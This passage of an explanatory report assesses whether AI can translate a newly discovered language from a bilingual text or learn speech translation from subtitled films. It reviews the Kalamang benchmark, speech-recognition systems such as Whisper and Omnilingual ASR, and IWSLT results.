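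These sentences were longer and more natural than the Kalamang ones, which tend to be short and come from the same linguist's documentation as the study materials. The Kalamang scores are probably higher than the method would achieve on a real text. Kanuri is also an imperfect substitute for an unknown language, because Google Translate has supported it since 2024.

The Rosetta milestone leaves models to work out which sense of a word is meant, and they can sometimes do so. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested translation from Manchu, the language of China's last dynasty. The dictionary entry for *oho* was "armpit", which made no sense in the sentence, but the model correctly analysed the word as a form of the verb "to be". Manchu often omits the subject, and in another sentence a similar example in the prompt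 helped the model supply a missing "I".

Training can improve the skill itself. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, took small models and had them practise on other little-documented languages, with dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. For each sentence the model produced several translations, and each received its chrF score r as a reward. The training then made translations more or less likely according to how far they stood from the group's average:

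Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive value makes that answer more likely in future. The method rewards any use of the prompt that improves the translation. The training languages did not include Kalamang.

Šnajdr and colleagues' training method raised a four-billion-parameter model's score for translation into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6, while ordinary training on the correct translations raised it only to 28.6. Into English, the model scored 38.4, compared with 38.2 when trained and tested without the grammar passages, 31.5 without the dictionary, and 29.3 without the example sentences. It translated a sentence meaning that Rustam wanted to bathe but felt cold as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", with the wrong tense and "and" for "but". These scores are lower than those of much larger models, but a leading lab could apply the method to its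 best system.

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) describes translation tests using artificial languages whose complete rules were in the prompt. Some models coped with vocabularies of a few hundred words, which suggests they can make some use of grammatical descriptions. Performance fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand words needed for a human language, so the size of a newly discovered language may be an obstacle to translating it.

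The other obstacle is the length of the bilingual text. In *ConlangBench* (2026), researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter model on sentence pairs in constructed languages. The model improved steadily on languages built from existing ones, but on languages invented from scratch it made little progress over the first 16,000 tokens of training text and then improved steeply. A newly discovered language with no known relatives would be more like the invented languages, and the survey question does not specify how long the bilingual document is. Training on a text is different from reading it in a prompt, though, so the same threshold may not apply.

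None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, and no Kalamang scores for them appear to be public.

### Akkadian and Linear A

Two better-known uses of AI on ancient languages involve different problems. In 2023 Gai Gutherz and colleagues trained a network to translate Akkadian, the language of ancient Babylonia and Assyria, using thousands of texts that scholars had already translated. Linear A, a script used on Crete until about 1450 BC, has no bilingual text at all. Researchers can guess the sounds of many of its signs because those signs also appear in a later script that they can read, but they don't know what the words mean.

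AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (June 2026) reported that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught engineer and acquaintance of the blog's author, believed he had read Linear A as an early Semitic language. Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) described a similar dispute over a preprint on the script of the ancient Indus civilisation. Even a correct decipherment would not meet the Rosetta milestone, which tests what a system can learn from a translation it already has.

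### Has AI met the milestone's conditions?

AI can do without explanations from a linguist. Grammatical explanations made little difference to the Kalamang scores once a model had enough examples. A separate word list helped more. The milestone does not include one, but a bilingual document that contains every word would partly replace it.

**As good as a team of experts.** There is no evidence that AI meets this condition. Models have matched one self-taught learner at translating English into Kalamang and one linguist at translating English into Kanuri. Several experts could check one another's guesses and spend months on a difficult passage, but nobody has measured how much better they would do.

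AI translation of a newly discovered language from a continuous bilingual text, rather than from separate sentences, remains untested. A continuous text gives more clues to the meaning of an uncertain word, but an early mistake can spread through the whole translation.

The milestone's bilingual document contains every word needed for the translation. In this respect, the milestone is easier than the Kalamang test, in which even the fullest prompt contained only about three quarters of the test's words. The count seems to treat each inflected form as a separate word, so some missing words were probably other forms of words that did appear. Full coverage should raise the scores of both AI and human experts, so it doesn't show which would do better.

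The Kalamang results up to 2024 probably meet the condition that the language be new to the model. The test sentences have been online since November 2020, as Aycock and colleagues acknowledge, but Gemini's very low score without any materials suggests that it had not learned the language from them. It will be harder to assume that Kalamang is new to later models, because MTOB is now a well-known test and its materials are public. A very high Kalamang score in 2026 would need to be checked by testing the model on a language whose records had never been online.

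On the published evidence, AI has not reached the Rosetta milestone. The evidence that the milestone is infeasible is much weaker, because the best results for translation into English come from models well behind the current ones, and no leading lab is known to have trained its strongest system for the task. A fair trial would need an undigitised bilingual text, a second text that uses only words found in the first, and a group of linguists willing to compete with the AI.

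## Can AI learn to translate speech in a new language from subtitled films?

AI can probably learn to do this if the subtitles translate what the actors say. If the subtitles are in the same language as the speech, AI could very likely learn to transcribe the speech, but it is much less certain that it could learn what the words mean. It is unclear from the survey question which kind of subtitles the films have.

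### What the films might contain

The system gets "films with subtitles in the new language", which could mean that both the speech and the subtitles are in that language, like captions for deaf viewers. Such films show how the language is written but contain no translations, so the pictures are the only direct evidence of meaning. For example, *bal* means "dog" in Kalamang, and the system can guess this if a dog is usually on screen when the word appears in the subtitles. This works badly for words like "yesterday", "owe" or "unless", and film characters often talk about things that aren't on screen.

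Alternatively, the films could be in English, with subtitles in the new language. Existing software can transcribe the English, which gives the system unlimited parallel text. But nobody in the films speaks the new language, so the system has to translate speech in a language it has encountered only as text.

The phrase "in the new language" could also describe the films rather than the subtitles. A film in the new language with English subtitles pairs speech with its translation. This is the easiest version of the task, because such pairs are the usual training data for speech translation.

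The films presumably contain speech in the new language, since the question is about translating speech. It is unclear whether the subtitles translate that speech or only transcribe it. The question also lacks a standard of quality, so a lenient judge might accept a system that conveys only the gist.

### How a system could learn from films

The system can begin with recordings that have no transcripts. In a method called wav2vec 2.0, researchers hide short stretches of a recording and train a network to pick out the true content of each one from a set of decoys. Training reduces this quantity:

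loss = −log { exp(s₀/κ) / [exp(s₀/κ) + exp(s₁/κ) + … + exp(s_K/κ)] }

Here s₀ measures how well the network's prediction matches the true stretch, s₁ to s_K measure how well it matches the K decoys, and κ is a constant. A network that can't distinguish the true stretch from 99 decoys gives the true stretch a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. At 90%, the loss is about 0.1. To reach 90%, the network has to represent the differences between speech sounds. Languages share many sounds, so training on hundreds of them helps the network learn a new one.

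The next step is to match sounds with letters. A subtitle gives the rough timing of a whole line but not of each letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) solves this by assigning a probability to every letter, and to a blank, in each short slice of audio. Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks turns a series of slices into text, so "bb-aal" and "b-a-ll" both become "bal". The probability of a transcript is the sum over every series that reduces to it:

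P(text | audio) = Σ p(a₁) × p(a₂) × … × p(a_T)

Here a₁ to a_T are the symbols chosen for the T slices. Training raises this sum for the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins.

The system can transcribe the speech and then translate the text, or it can produce English directly from the audio. With the first method, it can learn transcription and translation from separate data, but errors in the transcript carry over into the translation. The direct method avoids that problem but needs speech paired with translations.

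A text translator can also help train a speech translator, because text is easier to translate than speech. In *GMU Systems for the IWSLT 2025 Low-Resource Speech Translation Shared Task*, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2025) trained a speech translator to match both the correct translation and the word probabilities that a text translator produced from the transcript.

If the subtitles are in the same language as the speech, neither method has any translations to learn from. The system would have to rely on the pictures and on patterns in the text. The word for "dog" tends to appear near the words for "bark" and "leash" in many languages, and a model trained on a lot of text in two languages can use such patterns to match words between them. This has worked better for similar languages than for distant ones.

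### Transcribing a new language

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, showed that speech recognition systems could learn from ordinary web recordings with imperfect transcripts. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper was trained on about five million hours of audio and can transcribe 99 languages. Whisper also translates speech into English. Its third large version got 2.0% of characters wrong in a test of eight languages with plenty of data, but 22.6% in a different test of 81 languages.

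Omnilingual ASR, a speech recognition system Meta released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages. Meta first trained it on 4.3 million hours of audio without transcripts. In the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech for training, its largest version got an average of 3.1% of characters wrong. In the 546 languages with less than ten hours, it got 18.0% wrong.

Unlimited captioned films would provide far more than 50 hours of captioned speech in a new language. But films are harder to learn from than many speech collections. Much of the recorded speech available in rare languages is Bible reading, while films have music and overlapping voices, and their subtitles often shorten what the actors say.

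Keren and colleagues also tested how well several models transcribed 32 languages that they had left out of the transcribed training data. With no examples, the better of two ordinary models got 26.3% of characters wrong. A model trained to use examples in its prompt got 14.4% wrong after receiving ten recordings with transcripts. The untranscribed training audio may still have included some of these languages.

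German was one of the missing languages. The ordinary model wrote *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes", which is roughly how it sounds. The model with examples spelled *was* and *nächstes* correctly.

The 26.3% figure is the most relevant to English films subtitled in the new language, because these give the system no transcribed speech in that language to learn from. Many of the errors would probably be spelling mistakes like "vas", and a language model trained on the subtitles could correct some of them.

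A few examples in a prompt can't replace training on the films. In another experiment, Keren and colleagues gave the model five copies of the recording it had to transcribe, each with the correct transcript. It still had error rates of 10% to 16%, compared with 18% to 24% when it was given randomly chosen examples.

General-purpose models have the same limitation. In *Multimodal In-context Learning for ASR of Low-resource Languages*, Li and Niehues (2026) gave two LLMs that accept audio up to 100 transcribed recordings in three endangered languages. For Mboshi, a Bantu language, 25 examples cut one model's perplexity from 189 to 7. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so the model had learned something about the language from the examples. Both models still transcribed speech poorly when used directly, but they were more useful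 for choosing among ten candidate transcripts from a conventional recogniser.

The same two researchers had tried this with a text-only LLM in *In-context Language Learning for Endangered Languages in Speech Recognition* (2025). The gains were small in all four languages they tested. The largest was in Mboshi, where the share of wrong words fell from 31.1% to 30.2%. Always choosing the best candidate transcription would have lowered it to 22.7%.

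Google also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on recordings of Kalamang in 2024, with Kalamang materials in the prompt. The model only had to transcribe the speech. The Kalamang translation scores come from separate tests on written sentences.

### Translating speech with little data

Meta's SeamlessM4T, released in 2023, translates speech without a transcript. Keren and colleagues compared it with Whisper and with a version of Omnilingual ASR that they had adapted for translation. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a reference translation. On average across 81 languages translated into English, SeamlessM4T scored 24.0, the adapted Omnilingual model 23.5 and the second large version of Whisper 17.9.

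These scores are weak evidence of how well the systems would translate a new language, because all three had trained on speech paired with English translations. The Omnilingual model reused much of SeamlessM4T's training data, and its test on 32 languages missing from its training data covered only transcription.

Better evidence comes from the yearly contests of the International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign* (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32 teams took part across all the tasks that year. In one task, systems translated speech from ten languages or dialects with little training data. That task is more relevant here than automatic subtitling, in which systems write subtitles and don't learn a language from them.

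Meng and Anastasopoulos entered nine of the ten, using the second version of SeamlessM4T. The model's supervised training had not included five of the nine. The table shows how much translated speech Meng and Anastasopoulos had for these five, including some artificial data for Quechua.

| Language | Translated into | Hours of translated speech |
|---|---|---|
| Bemba | English | 167 |
| Tunisian Arabic | English | 161 |
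| Fongbe | French | 47 |
| Bhojpuri | Hindi | 20 |
| Quechua | Spanish | 9 |

Training directly on translated speech gave strong results for every language except Quechua, for which the organisers had supplied only 1.6 hours. For the languages new to the model, first training the part that processes speech on transcription helped considerably. Captioned films could also supply this transcription training.

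Results for Bemba, a Bantu language with more than ten million speakers, show roughly how much a system can learn from a modest amount of data. After training on 167 hours of Bemba speech, the running time of about 80 films, the model got 9% of characters and 30% of words wrong when transcribing. Meng and Anastasopoulos also trained Meta's text translator NLLB on the written Bemba sentences and their translations, and its score rose from 8.6 to 30.4 BLEU. However, NLLB already supported Bemba, so the language wasn't new to it.

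Other teams got more from the same data. In *KIT's Low-resource Speech Translation Systems for IWSLT2025* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues gained about 1.5 BLEU points by combining direct translation with translation through a transcript. Outside the contest, Dauvet et al. (2025), in *Reassessing Speech Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, report that their training method multiplied BLEU scores by up to 5.8 when translating related languages into English. A gain that large requires a low starting score, and a language with no known relatives would not benefit in the same way.

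The 2026 contest included one such language, Mapuzugun, which is spoken by the Mapuche people of Chile and Argentina and has no known relatives. IWSLT gave teams more than 130 hours of speech with transcripts and Spanish translations. The organisers also encouraged teams to build one system for as many languages as possible. Because the speech came with translations, as it did in 2025, the task resembles learning from films with subtitles in a known language.

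### Judging whether the task is feasible

None of these systems learned a language from films, but the survey's milestone requires only that a leading lab could build such a system within a year. Levermore counted only public achievements when he marked the milestone as not reached. If judges always require a public demonstration, a task that no lab cares about will never count as feasible, however easy it becomes.

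Labs have little reason to attempt this task. A language with unlimited subtitled films would almost certainly have plenty of translated text as well, and a company that wanted to support the language would use both. A fair test would need an artificial restriction. For example, a lab could remove all Turkish from its training data, train a new model, and then give it only Turkish films with subtitles. The lab couldn't use an existing LLM, because those have already been trained on a great deal of Turkish. Anyone judging the forecast has to estimate how well such an experiment would turn out.

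The best argument for counting the milestone as reached is that the separate parts already work and the survey allows far more data than any of the low-resource experiments had. If the films have English subtitles, the lab would only be repeating a standard method with more data. If the films are in English, their subtitles provide the parallel text, and Omnilingual ASR's results suggest that a system could get about three quarters of the characters right in a language it had never learned to transcribe.

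Even if the subtitles were in the same language as the speech, the lab would have accurate transcripts and enough text to train an LLM to write the language fluently. The model could then learn the meanings of common words from the pictures. The resulting translation might be rough, but a rough translation would still count under the question's wording.

The best argument that AI can't do this applies to films captioned in the language being spoken. A system could transcribe every word of such a film without knowing what any of them meant, and all the speech translation results above depended on translations that people or other software had supplied. Text patterns can lead it to confuse words like "dog" and "cat", which appear in similar sentences, and a picture rarely shows whether a sentence is a promise, a denial or a memory. A lab can scale up a known method within the one-year limit,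 but it might need longer to find out how to learn meanings from films.

The case that AI can learn to do this is convincing if the subtitles translate the speech. For films in the new language with English subtitles, it was probably feasible by 2023, when SeamlessM4T came out. For English films with subtitles in the new language, it was probably feasible by 2025, at least for languages spelled as they are pronounced. If the speech and subtitles are both in the new language, a rough translation system is perhaps slightly more likely than not to be feasible in late 2026. This last estimate is the least certain because it depends on a system being able to learn meanings without translations, which none of these experiments tested.
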